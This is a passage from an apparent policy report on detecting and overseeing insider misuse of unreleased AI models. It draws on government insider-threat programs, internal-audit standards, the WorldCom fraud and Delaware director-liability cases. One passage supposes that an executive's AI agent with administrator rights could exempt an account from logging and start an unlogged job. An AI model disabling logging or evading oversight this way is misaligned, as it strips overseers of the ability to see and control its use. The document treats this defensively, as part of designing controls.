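The Air Force Inspector General concluded that Teixeira alone was responsible for the leak but that members of his unit had enabled it. They failed to take proper action after at least four security incidents, as CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action*. Colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified material, and supervisors had told him to stop looking into intelligence he didn't need. According to the Inspector General, a few people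 who knew most about his behavior deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, fearing an overreaction. If any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended months sooner.

Technical controls were missing as well. The Inspector General found that night-shift staff could print large amounts of classified material without supervision, and that nobody monitored print jobs. Under the 2012 standards, agencies must give their insider threat programs a range of data, including print logs.

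Even so, people in the unit had already done the reviewing and knew something was wrong without better software. Reporting failed because those who liked Teixeira or found him useful could decide how much to tell security officials. A research manager at an AI company who catches a valued engineer misusing a model would face the same temptation to hold back information. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people over the case, which at least shows other supervisors that they can be punished for keeping quiet. Teixeira pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

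### What the auditors found

Official audits suggest that implementation was slow and uneven. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Insider Threats* (2015) that the parts of the Department of Defense (DoD) it examined had begun to build the required programs. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2015) found that the military services did not yet fully comply with the requirements for user activity monitoring, and that they lacked guidance and consistent resources from the department.

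Reporting was still patchy seven years later. All Defense Department components are supposed to report insider incidents to a central office, partly so that it can connect them. The inspector general's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) found that the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps and two defense agencies did not consistently report incidents to the central office. About six years after the reporting requirement began, officials agreed to set up a process for checking compliance.

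The Department of Energy, which looks after the US nuclear weapons stockpile, did worse. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that the department still had not put seven required measures in place more than eight years after it set up its program. Between 2015 and 2022, reviewers from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA, the department's own assessment office and the Task Force made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but the department did not formally track what it did about them. The standards call for a yearly report, but the latest one that GAO could review covered 2017.

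GAO attributed part of the problem to how the Department of Energy divided responsibility for the program. The senior official responsible for it worked in the security office, but a counterintelligence office that reported separately to the Secretary of Energy controlled analysis and response, the program's most important work. GAO also found that the program lacked a formal independent assessment of whether it complied with the rules (Defense One, 2023). The department accepted GAO's recommendations.

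The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security for an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts, according to HSToday. In April 2026, GAO reported that the agency had documented 815 security violations and 1,032 open vulnerabilities at contractors, based on more than 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025. ExecutiveGov reported that nearly 60% of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. These figures cover contractor security as a whole, so they are only weak evidence about insider monitoring.

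None of these audits measured how many dangerous insiders the monitoring caught or deterred. They mostly checked whether agencies had built the required parts and used them as intended, so the results don't show whether an agency would catch another insider like Teixeira. They do show that basic work can go undone for years, despite a binding order and repeated outside reviews, when nobody is accountable for each open finding.

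### What an AI company could copy

A company could adopt many of these monitoring measures, including everything in the table below, without government powers, subject to employment and privacy law.

| Feature | On classified networks | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Senior official with direct access to the agency head | Senior employee with direct access to the board as well as the chief executive |
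| Combined records | Hub joins computer, security and personnel data | Join usage records to permissions, code changes and relevant personnel records |
| Content | Keystrokes, screens and application content | Prompts and responses, with human typing marked apart from agents' requests |
| Consent | Signed agreement and banner | Signed agreement before anyone uses an unreleased or helpful-only model |
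| Secrecy of alerts | Kept from information technology staff | Kept from the engineers who maintain the logs, and from executives |
| Outside check | Task Force assessment | Outside assessment, with a named person and a deadline for each finding |

The first row departs from the government's design on purpose, because the chief executive is a possible suspect.

A company should also copy the order's protection for whistleblowers, which bars insider threat programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Without a similar limit, a company could use its monitoring to find out which employee had talked to a regulator.

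Security clearances are much harder for an AI company to imitate. The government investigates people before giving them access to classified information, keeps checking their finances and foreign contacts, and can end their access at every agency and contractor at once. An AI company can run background checks and dismiss people, but a dismissed researcher may be working for a competitor within weeks.

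Criminal law is another difference. Someone who leaks classified information can go to prison, but an executive who uses an unreleased model to plan a political campaign may have broken only a company policy, which the executive has the power to change.

The government also has leverage over the contractor itself, because a company that refuses a security review can lose its classified business. Officials could extend that leverage without creating a new kind of clearance, for example by refusing to buy models from any developer that does not monitor internal use of its strongest systems, whether or not those systems handle classified information. This would work only if the developer wanted the government's business and officials were willing to go without its models.

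## How internal auditors test whether staff use is recorded and reviewed

A company that adopted all of those measures would still have to check whether they worked. Its security team is badly placed to do this because it would be assessing its own work, and its directors have little time. Large companies usually give this job to internal auditors.

### The three lines model and the audit standards

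The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, divides the work of controlling risk into three lines. The first line is everyone who does a company's ordinary work and manages its risks. At an AI company this includes the research managers who grant permissions and the engineers who run the logging system. The second line is made up of specialists who monitor and challenge the first, such as the security analysts who triage alerts. The third line, internal audit, tests the work of both and makes no management decisions. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page dates the current version of the model to 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision kept the core structure.

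Even an excellent security team may not count as the third line. In the previous version of the model, the IIA wrote that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. The internal checking team in the White House Accord's second layer would also lack full independence unless the company kept it outside management.

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) explain how to keep internal audit, the third line, independent. They took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The chief audit executive, who leads internal audit, reports directly to the board. The board authorizes the executive's appointment and removal, approves the audit plan and budget, and should meet the executive without managers present at least once a year. Auditors need unrestricted access to records, staff and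 property.

Every year the chief audit executive must tell the board whether internal audit is still independent. The standards' examples of impairment include managers withholding records, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget until the auditors can't do their job. If the chief audit executive and senior managers disagree about a finding, the board must hear the facts. The chief audit executive normally tells managers about private conversations with the board, but the IIA makes an exception when the conversation is about a senior manager's impropriety, as it would be if an auditor's evidence pointed to a vice president.

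Auditors also can't check their own recent work. Medway Council, an English local authority, lists this rule in its own review against the standards. An auditor who was responsible for an activity in the past 12 months is not considered objective about it. If an AI company recruited an auditor from its logging team, that person would have to wait a year before auditing the logs. Under guidance from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks' internal auditors should not design or operate controls, and must be free to examine any part of the bank on their own initiative.

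These are professional rules, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organization is required to have internal audit. The rules also leave the chief executive some influence. The IIA recommends that the chief audit executive report to the chief executive on administrative matters, and managers can give the board their views on hiring and removing the chief audit executive.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

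Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. Internal audit gives them a second source of information. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. For example, if a security team says it reviewed every serious alert last quarter, internal audit would check whether it did.

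Schuett expects auditors to be most useful where a company has a reason to deceive itself. Developers' safety frameworks commit them to pause when their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether the company was only following the procedure without seriously assessing its safeguards. They could also take reports from employees who don't trust their managers.

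Schuett cites OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, as a cautionary example. The directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett admits it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. That seems right, because an auditor can tell directors that a report is wrong but can't make them respond well.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audits into three levels and compares what each costs, how quickly its findings go out of date, and how much it disrupts releases.

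| Level | What auditors test | Cost | Speed at which findings go stale | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals, filters | High | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who oversees, how problems reach the board | Low | Low | Low |
| All three together | The whole chain | High | Low | Medium |

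These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The low rating for staleness in the last row looks too low, since a model-level finding goes out of date just as fast when auditors combine it with other findings. The general pattern is still plausible, because people invent new ways to get past a model's refusals all the time, while companies rebuild their logging systems less often.

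Checking usage records is part of a system-level audit. A governance audit is cheaper because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but it can miss a control that is documented and not carried out. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known vulnerabilities. Governance auditors at an AI company might similarly find a good policy on recording staff use but miss an account whose use is not logged.

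An in-house audit team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive records with it, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Companies can also change the mix over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced internal audit to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

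Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, which is slow for a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues note that the computing power used in training doubles roughly every six months, and that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Full quarterly audits are rare because each takes weeks of other employees' time. The alternatives are a rapid review, lasting six to eight weeks, after a shock, and continuous auditing, in which software constantly tests controls. Continuous auditing suits logging well, although somebody then has to audit the software. It can also check log entries before they are deleted. If a company keeps entries for 30 days, a yearly audit can read only about a twelfth of the year's use.

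Auditors can judge from policies whether a control is well designed, but they need the records to judge whether it works. Those records may contain research secrets or dangerous biological information. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which general auditors use ordinary company systems to read policies and technical specialists read the sensitive material in a clean room. The clean room is a closed computing environment that has no outside network, prevents data from being copied or exported, and logs everything the auditors do. OpenAI set some precedent for limited access when it gave the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research time-limited and rate-limited access to the private reasoning of two models. Auditors who can't get enough evidence should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion, and explain why.

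Auditors could still overlook insider misuse. Gomez and colleagues include an invented risk register to show how auditors set priorities. In it, internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8 and has no date of last assessment, while theft of a model's weights by a state scores 15. Their sample audit plan allots 280 days to cyber-capability tests, safety filters and incident response. Auditors who ranked real risks this way would probably reach usage logging late.

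### One audit of usage logging

Suppose a board committee asks whether the company records and reviews all staff use of its unreleased models. The auditors first turn this into claims they can test. Say that company policy is to log every request in full, keep each entry for 30 days and have an analyst look at every serious alert within a day. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The auditors then list every route to a model. Staff might use an internal chat page, a coding agent, an interface for automated requests, a testing tool, or a research machine that loads the model's weights directly. The logging team's list covers only the routes that team knows about, so the auditors build their own from other evidence, such as which machines hold copies of the weights and which jobs are running on the company's chips. Any route that sends nothing to the log is itself a finding. Side routes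 deserve particular attention because Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters affected contractors rather than ordinary users.

Next, the auditors compare the number of requests counted by the inference servers, the machines that run the model, with the number of log entries. Each request should have its own entry. Suppose the servers answered 1,204,000 requests in a week and the log holds 1,198,000 entries. The auditors trace the missing 6,000 and find that 4,500 were automatic health checks, 1,300 were repeats that the log had merged, and 200 came from an account that somebody had exempted from logging. The 99.5% match alone would not have revealed that exemption. This comparison works only if the counts come from separate systems, and it can't reveal use on a server that the auditors never found.

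The auditors also plant test queries. They send harmless requests, each containing a searchable nonsense phrase, through every route and check that the log shows the full text, the right person and the right permission. A few requests should also set off an alert, for example by using a helpful-only model the day after a permission expires. The analysts shouldn't know when the test will happen, but one or two senior people should, in case the alert causes a real emergency. Testing with a special audit account proves little, because the software may treat it differently, so the auditors should also use some ordinary accounts, including at least one executive's, with their owners' consent.

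To test the review, the auditors draw 60 closed alerts at random and repeat the triage. They read the original records and the permission, and reach their own conclusion before looking at the analyst's. If an analyst dismissed an alert without checking the permission, the auditors count it as a failure even if the employee did nothing wrong, because the same shortcut would have cleared a guilty person.

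To test retention, auditors search for their own test queries after 29 days and again after 31. They list everyone who can delete entries, shorten the retention period or exempt an account, and check that these actions are recorded in a separate system that those people can't edit. They also check that analysts saved the evidence for open cases. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, routine deletion had removed key data before anyone investigated an incident. The suggested fix is to keep flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days.

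The auditors send the final report to management and the board committee, with a severity, an owner and a deadline for each finding. Before they close a finding, they repeat the test that failed, so that repairs don't go untracked, as they did at the US Department of Energy.

### What a sample of 60 can show

If the auditors find no failures in their 60 alerts, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 4.9%. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. One failure would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

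The same arithmetic applies to a sample of sessions. With a million sessions, a limit of 4.9% is consistent with as many as 49,000 failures.

| Random items checked, no failures found | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures that could remain in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 49,000 |
| 299 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

Random samples are far worse at finding one particular act. If an employee misused a model in one session out of a million, a random sample of 60 sessions would have a 0.006% chance of including it. If the employee misused the model in 100 sessions, the chance of including at least one would still be only about 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of including one specific session, the auditors would have to read 950,000 sessions.

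Internal audits test the controls on staff use of models and seldom uncover misuse itself. A board can conclude from a clean report that the company probably records and reviews most use, but it learns very little about whether anyone misused a model last month. The security team is responsible for detecting misuse through daily monitoring.

Auditors are more likely to find serious misuse if they concentrate their sampling where misuse would do the most harm. If staff ran 400 sessions on helpful-only models in a month, a random sample of 60 would have a 15% chance of including any particular session, but the auditors could reasonably read all 400. They should also look at every exempted account, because failures that an insider arranges aren't spread evenly through the records. And they have to draw some of the sample from the servers' own records, because a sample from the log can't include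 sessions that the log missed.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this kind of audit. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 requires a company that signs to define, assign and document responsibility for assessing whether it adequately identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks. These are, roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models. The results of the assessment must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does the assessment, so it can comply without creating an internal audit department.

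The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company's safety framework to describe how it allocates these responsibilities. The framework must consider models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells, so it can cover internal deployment. Signatories notify the EU's AI Office of the framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has a part on risk responsibility that also covers adequate resources and a healthy risk culture.

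Commitment 8 doesn't require anyone to test the log of staff use. A company could reasonably include the log when assessing the risk that an employee gets help with a biological weapon. It would have less reason to include it when assessing the risk that an employee steals trade secrets, since such theft is hardly a systemic risk. A developer may also decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

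### Which developers have internal auditors

Schuett looked at public information from 2024 and found no sign of an internal audit function at any frontier AI developer, but cautioned that a company might have one without disclosing it, or under another name. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, and their boards' audit committees do oversee internal auditors. But internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, so having internal auditors is weak evidence that anyone tests records of AI use.

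Little had changed by December 2025. Gomez and colleagues found that developers paid outsiders to test particular models and obtained security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone checked company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Anthropic has a related team, Alignment Stress-Testing, whose job is to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail. That work is useful, but it challenges the company's claims about its models, whereas an audit of usage records examines what staff did.

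### Expertise, speed and founders

Schuett concedes that few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and suggests that developers train auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. The shortage is less serious for usage records than for tests of dangerous capabilities, because comparing two counts and checking who can delete a file are ordinary computer-audit tasks. Auditors would need an expert to repeat the triage of a biology session, but they could borrow one for a few days.

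Schuett expects that auditors who find flaws in a risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months, but argues that rushing can cost a developer more. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. An audit of staff logs, by contrast, should rarely delay a release. A harder problem is that the list of routes goes out of date whenever a team builds a new tool. A company could deal with this by refusing to connect any tool to an unreleased model until the tool sends its records to the log.

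Founder dominance is harder to address. Schuett warns that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors even when the formal reporting lines are correct, and recommends outside auditors as a complement. The IIA standards help by letting the board appoint and remove the chief audit executive. That protects an auditor only if the directors are willing to oppose the founder, and a founder with enough votes can replace the directors. Outside auditors who depend on the same board for their contract have a milder version of this problem, but they can still put a finding in writing, where a regulator or court might later read it.

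## Checking the executives who can override the controls

The audit in that example would miss a chief executive who tells the logging team to ignore unrecorded use. Auditors call it management override when senior managers use their authority to bypass controls that otherwise work. Financial auditors have to plan for it in every audit, however honest the managers seem.

### What financial auditors have to assume

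The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, its standard on fraud, auditors start from the premise that managers can falsify records themselves or get employees to do it for them. Because override can take unpredictable forms, auditors must always do three things:

1. Test journal entries, the individual postings that make up a company's accounts. Suspicious ones include round numbers, entries with little explanation, and entries by people who don't usually make them.
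2. Compare the previous year's estimates with what actually happened, to see whether managers' judgments lean in a convenient direction.
3. Find out the business purpose of any large and unusual transaction.

Evidence of fraud by senior managers goes directly to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors.

The international equivalent is International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 240, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued a revised version in 2025 (IAASB, 2025). It takes effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts. Auditors must treat override as a fraud risk whatever they think of the managers, and must make some of their tests unpredictable.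 The IAASB also warns that conditions favour override when one person dominates a company, which is relevant to developers whose founders still run them.

Under the revised ISA 240, auditors must also obtain evidence that the list of journal entries is complete. Otherwise a manager could hide an entry by leaving it off the list. Skipping this check was among the common failings that PCAOB staff listed in January 2025, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025).

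Even a careful audit can fail if several people agree on the same false story, as the PCAOB acknowledges.

### The same tests applied to model use

Both standards are about financial statements, and neither contains a test of how executives use AI models, so what follows is an analogy. The closest match is a passage in ISA 240 on general computer controls, which mentions restricting powerful accounts and reviewing system logs.

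The equivalent of a journal entry is an executive-granted exemption from logging or permission to use a restricted model. There should be few of these, so auditors can test all of them. They should take the list from the logging system's change history, because a list from the executive's office may be incomplete. The warning signs are similar to those for journal entries: no stated reason, no end date, a rarely used account, or approval from someone who doesn't normally give it.

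To check that the logs are complete, auditors look for gaps in the records of executives' accounts. If an executive's laptop connected to the model servers on nine days in a month but the log shows sessions on only six, the auditors would ask about the other three. They should also question an executive who has no entries, since the most likely explanation is that someone else is using the model on the executive's behalf.

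Permissions contain estimates too. If an executive said five people needed a helpful-only model for 14 days to run a safety test, the auditors can check afterwards who used it, for how long and for what. One overrun means little, but if the same executive's requests are always too broad, that suggests bias.

The equivalent of an unusual transaction is a very large computing job, or one whose results only a few people may see. Auditors would ask who requested the job, what it was for and whether the stated purpose needed that much computing power. One of the PCAOB's warning signs is a manager who cares more about how the company accounts for a transaction than about its substance. An executive who cares more about keeping a job out of the logs than about the job itself should cause similar concern.

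Finally, auditors have to trace requests that assistants and AI agents make on an executive's behalf. They could list every person and agent able to act for the executive, then trace a sample of their requests back to the original instruction. Searching only for the executive's name would miss most of these requests.

### How WorldCom's internal auditors got past the finance chief

The American telephone company WorldCom made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Much of the fraud concerned the costs of carrying calls, known as line costs, which should have reduced profit immediately. Over five quarters, finance staff moved $3.852 billion of these costs into asset accounts, which made profits look larger.

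Three directors who joined the board after the scandal broke investigated it. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had directed the fraud with help from the controller, David Myers. Junior accountants entered many of the entries in the ledger, so searching it for Sullivan's name would probably have found little.

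Executives also limited what auditors and the board could see. In July 2001, after learning that internal auditors were reviewing line costs, Myers had the employee in charge of the accounting system's security block them from the area that showed head-office adjustments. WorldCom staff repeatedly refused to give the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, access to the computerized ledger. In May 2002 Sullivan had a slide for the board changed so that it no longer listed separately the spending that contained the false entries.

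That month the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, brought forward an audit of capital spending. Her team heard about unexplained "prepaid capacity" entries of roughly $800 million a quarter. Myers emailed her questioning whether the audit was worth doing. On 11 June Sullivan, who planned to have cleaned things up by the third quarter, asked her to wait until then and to examine only the second quarter's figures. Cooper continued the audit. One of her managers, Gene Morse, had gained access to the journal-entry system and found the entries easily because they were huge and in round numbers.

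According to WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*, which the company gave to the US securities regulator, Cooper contacted the audit committee's chairman, Max Bobbitt, on about 12 June. Bobbitt and the new outside auditor, KPMG, thought 14 June was too early to tell the full committee. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for the documents behind the entries, until Myers admitted he had none. Three days later Sullivan asked Bobbitt for more time before the committee heard about it. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that afternoon. On 25 June the board fired Sullivan and the company announced the false accounting.

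Cooper's access to Bobbitt, the committee's chairman, mattered because Sullivan could put pressure on Cooper, whose department partly reported to him, but had no authority over Bobbitt. The committee acted less than a week after it got the evidence.

Still, the fraud had run for about three years, and the audit that exposed it began only after the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned in April 2002. Beresford and colleagues found that the audit committee had met for only three to five hours a year, and found no sign that any employee had taken accounting concerns to internal audit before that April. Some employees thought internal audit reported to Sullivan, and one senior manager had never heard of it. The investigators could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, so their account of who knew what is incomplete.

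### How often executives commit fraud, and who finds out

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collected 2,402 cases of workplace fraud that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The figures below come from its report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026).

| Main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
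|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Owners and executives make up far less than 16% of most workforces, so they are overrepresented in these cases. Their true share of fraud could be even higher, because the sample includes only discovered and investigated frauds, and executives are better placed than other staff to prevent both discovery and investigation. But these cases involve financial fraud, so they don't measure how often executives misuse AI models.

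Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees. An AI company that wants to catch executives who override the controls should therefore put at least as much effort into making it safe for staff to report them as into improving its detection software.

Half of the executives' frauds lasted 23 months or more before they were detected. A company that deleted log entries after 30 days would by then have lost at least 22 months of evidence, which is a good reason to keep the records of executives' use for several years.

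Surprisingly, ACFE members named override of existing controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every level, from junior employees to owners. The executives' cases stood out for poor "tone at the top", which examiners blamed in another fifth of them.

### A chief executive orders an unlogged job

Suppose a chief executive tells the head of infrastructure to run an unreleased, helpful-only model on 512 chips over three weekends, with logging switched off. The stated reason is a secret acquisition. (The example is invented.)

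| Person | What they would know | Could they refuse? | Whom they could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of infrastructure | The order and the stated reason | Yes, at some risk to their job | The audit committee's chair |
| Engineer who changes the logging | That one account is exempt, but perhaps not why | Yes, if company rules forbid the change | The chief audit executive |
| Security analyst | That a server is busy and its log is empty | No, but they could open a case | The chief audit executive, if the head of security is involved |
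| Finance analyst | That the company paid for the chips | No, because the job is over by then | Internal audit |
| Chief of staff | Possibly the real purpose | Yes, at some risk to their job | The audit committee's chair |

The finance analyst would probably not notice the job, which uses 512 × 48 × 3 = 73,728 chip-hours. If the company has 100,000 chips, that is about 0.1% of the 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. To find it, somebody would have to compare the list of jobs with the log, one job at a time.

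The others have a harder problem, because a secret acquisition is a plausible reason and an engineer can't be expected to judge whether the chief executive is lying. At WorldCom, some employees who learned about the false entries assumed that Sullivan, who had a good reputation, had found a legitimate accounting loophole.

The engineer would not have to make that judgment under a simple rule that nobody, including the chief executive, may use a frontier model without a log. A chief executive normally decides which uses the company authorizes, but if only the board can change this rule, breaking it is misuse whatever the purpose.

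AI agents could reduce the number of witnesses. If the chief executive's own agent had administrator rights, it could exempt the account from logging and start the job without involving any of the first three people. Executives and their agents should therefore have no power to change logging, and any change should need approval from two people who answer to different managers.

### Protecting the auditor and the logs

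An employee who refuses the order needs someone to report it to, and the obvious choice is the chief audit executive. Under the internal audit standards, the board already controls that person's appointment and removal and approves the audit budget. The budget matters because a chief executive can weaken an auditor by underfunding the department. WorldCom had one internal auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. The independent directors should also decide the chief audit executive's pay and hear that person's side before agreeing to a dismissal. The head of security needs similar protection, at least while investigating an executive.

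The logs also need protection. When WorldCom's general counsel learned of the false entries, he had a notice sent telling Sullivan, Myers and others to preserve their records. That was the right step, but it relied on the suspects to obey. An AI company could avoid relying on suspects by sending a copy of each log entry, as it is made, to an outside custodian such as a specialist storage firm. The company would encrypt the copies so that the custodian couldn't read them, and the custodian would need the audit committee's consent to delete anything early.

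A company unwilling to share its research secrets could send only a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one character of the entry produces a different code, so an auditor could tell that somebody had altered it. A hash can't restore a deleted entry, though. Neither method helps with a session the company never logged, so auditors would still need the servers' own counts.

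### The case for confidentiality

A chief executive may use a model for confidential work, such as planning an acquisition, preparing for a lawsuit or dealing with a complaint about a colleague, and a leak could do real damage. Beresford and colleagues accepted that "confidentiality is a legitimate concern", but found that WorldCom's executives had used confidentiality to hide information from people who needed it.

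As with research secrets, the company can protect a secret acquisition by restricting who reads the log. Reviewers could begin with the time, the model, the permission and the amount of computing power, none of which reveals much about an acquisition. If something looked wrong, the audit committee's chair could authorize one auditor to read the text after a lawyer had removed any legal advice the company is entitled to keep private. A secret acquisition is a weak excuse anyway, because a large one would normally need the board's approval.

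This arrangement needs an exception for when the chief executive is investigating the committee's chair. In that case, another independent director would have to decide who reads the log.

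## The board's legal duty to oversee misuse by insiders

All these safeguards against a chief executive depend on directors wanting to know what happened. Delaware law gives them a reason to, because shareholders can sue them for failing to oversee the company. But directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, and most of these claims fail before trial.

Delaware matters because the state where a company incorporates sets its directors' duties, and most frontier developers chose Delaware.

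### How the Caremark duty developed

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing by employees. Chancellor William Allen read that holding narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, had to pay about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reporting system they consider adequate. Lawyers now call this the Caremark duty.

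Allen let directors decide how detailed the system should be, and he accepted that no system would catch everything. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. He thought a test this hard to meet was probably good for shareholders, because capable people would otherwise refuse to serve as directors. He also found the claims against Caremark's directors extremely weak.

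The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), where Justice Randy Holland set out two branches. Directors can be liable if:

1. they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls; or
2. they set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

Under either branch, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. This requirement defeats most claims. Delaware allows a company's charter to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, and such clauses are nearly universal. They don't cover bad faith, so shareholders who want damages have to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

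*Stone* concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees had not reported suspicious transactions to the government. At least one employee had suspected a fraudulent scheme in 2000. But the bank had a compliance department of 19 people, the official in charge briefed the board every year, and a board committee checked the compliance program every quarter. Holland concluded that the employees' failure to report problems to the directors did not by itself make the directors liable.

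The Delaware Supreme Court applied the first branch more forcefully in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015, recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The lower court dismissed a shareholder's case because it thought he was complaining that Blue Bell's controls worked badly, rather than that the company had none. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the Supreme Court reversed. The board had no food safety committee, and the complaint supported an inference that the directors had "made no effort" to monitor the safety of the company's only product at board level.

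Food safety was critical to Blue Bell's business, and courts examine such risks more closely. Control over unreleased models is probably just as critical to a frontier developer. But Blue Bell also had to obey food safety laws, and that mattered a great deal in later cases.

### Two Boeing cases with opposite results

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss their claim that the board had failed to oversee airplane safety. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and required a new board committee on aerospace safety.

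In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. Zurn dismissed this second case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). By then the board was discussing airplane safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

The shareholders spent 95 pages of their complaint on reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly all were red flags. Zurn worried that this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She found that the reports described general manufacturing risks and managers' efforts to reduce them, and gave no notice of continuing legal violations.

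Directors at an AI company therefore protect themselves by asking for regular reports on staff misuse. The reports create legal risk for the directors only if they see a serious violation and do nothing. Directors should also keep good minutes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that they should document their oversight in a form the company can show to shareholders. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) advises them to check that their monitoring and reporting provide meaningful oversight.

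CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to corporate officers within their own areas of responsibility. A head of security could therefore be liable for deliberately failing to act on alerts. The court also presumed that officers and directors respond to red flags in good faith, so a poor response alone does not make them liable.

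Some oversight claims against officers survive motions to dismiss. In September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss oversight claims in a case about the drug maker Teligent. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) treats the decision as a warning to boards and officers.

### SolarWinds and the problem of business risk

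SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value after it discovered the attack in December 2020. Shareholders sued the directors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission brought a separate case against the company.

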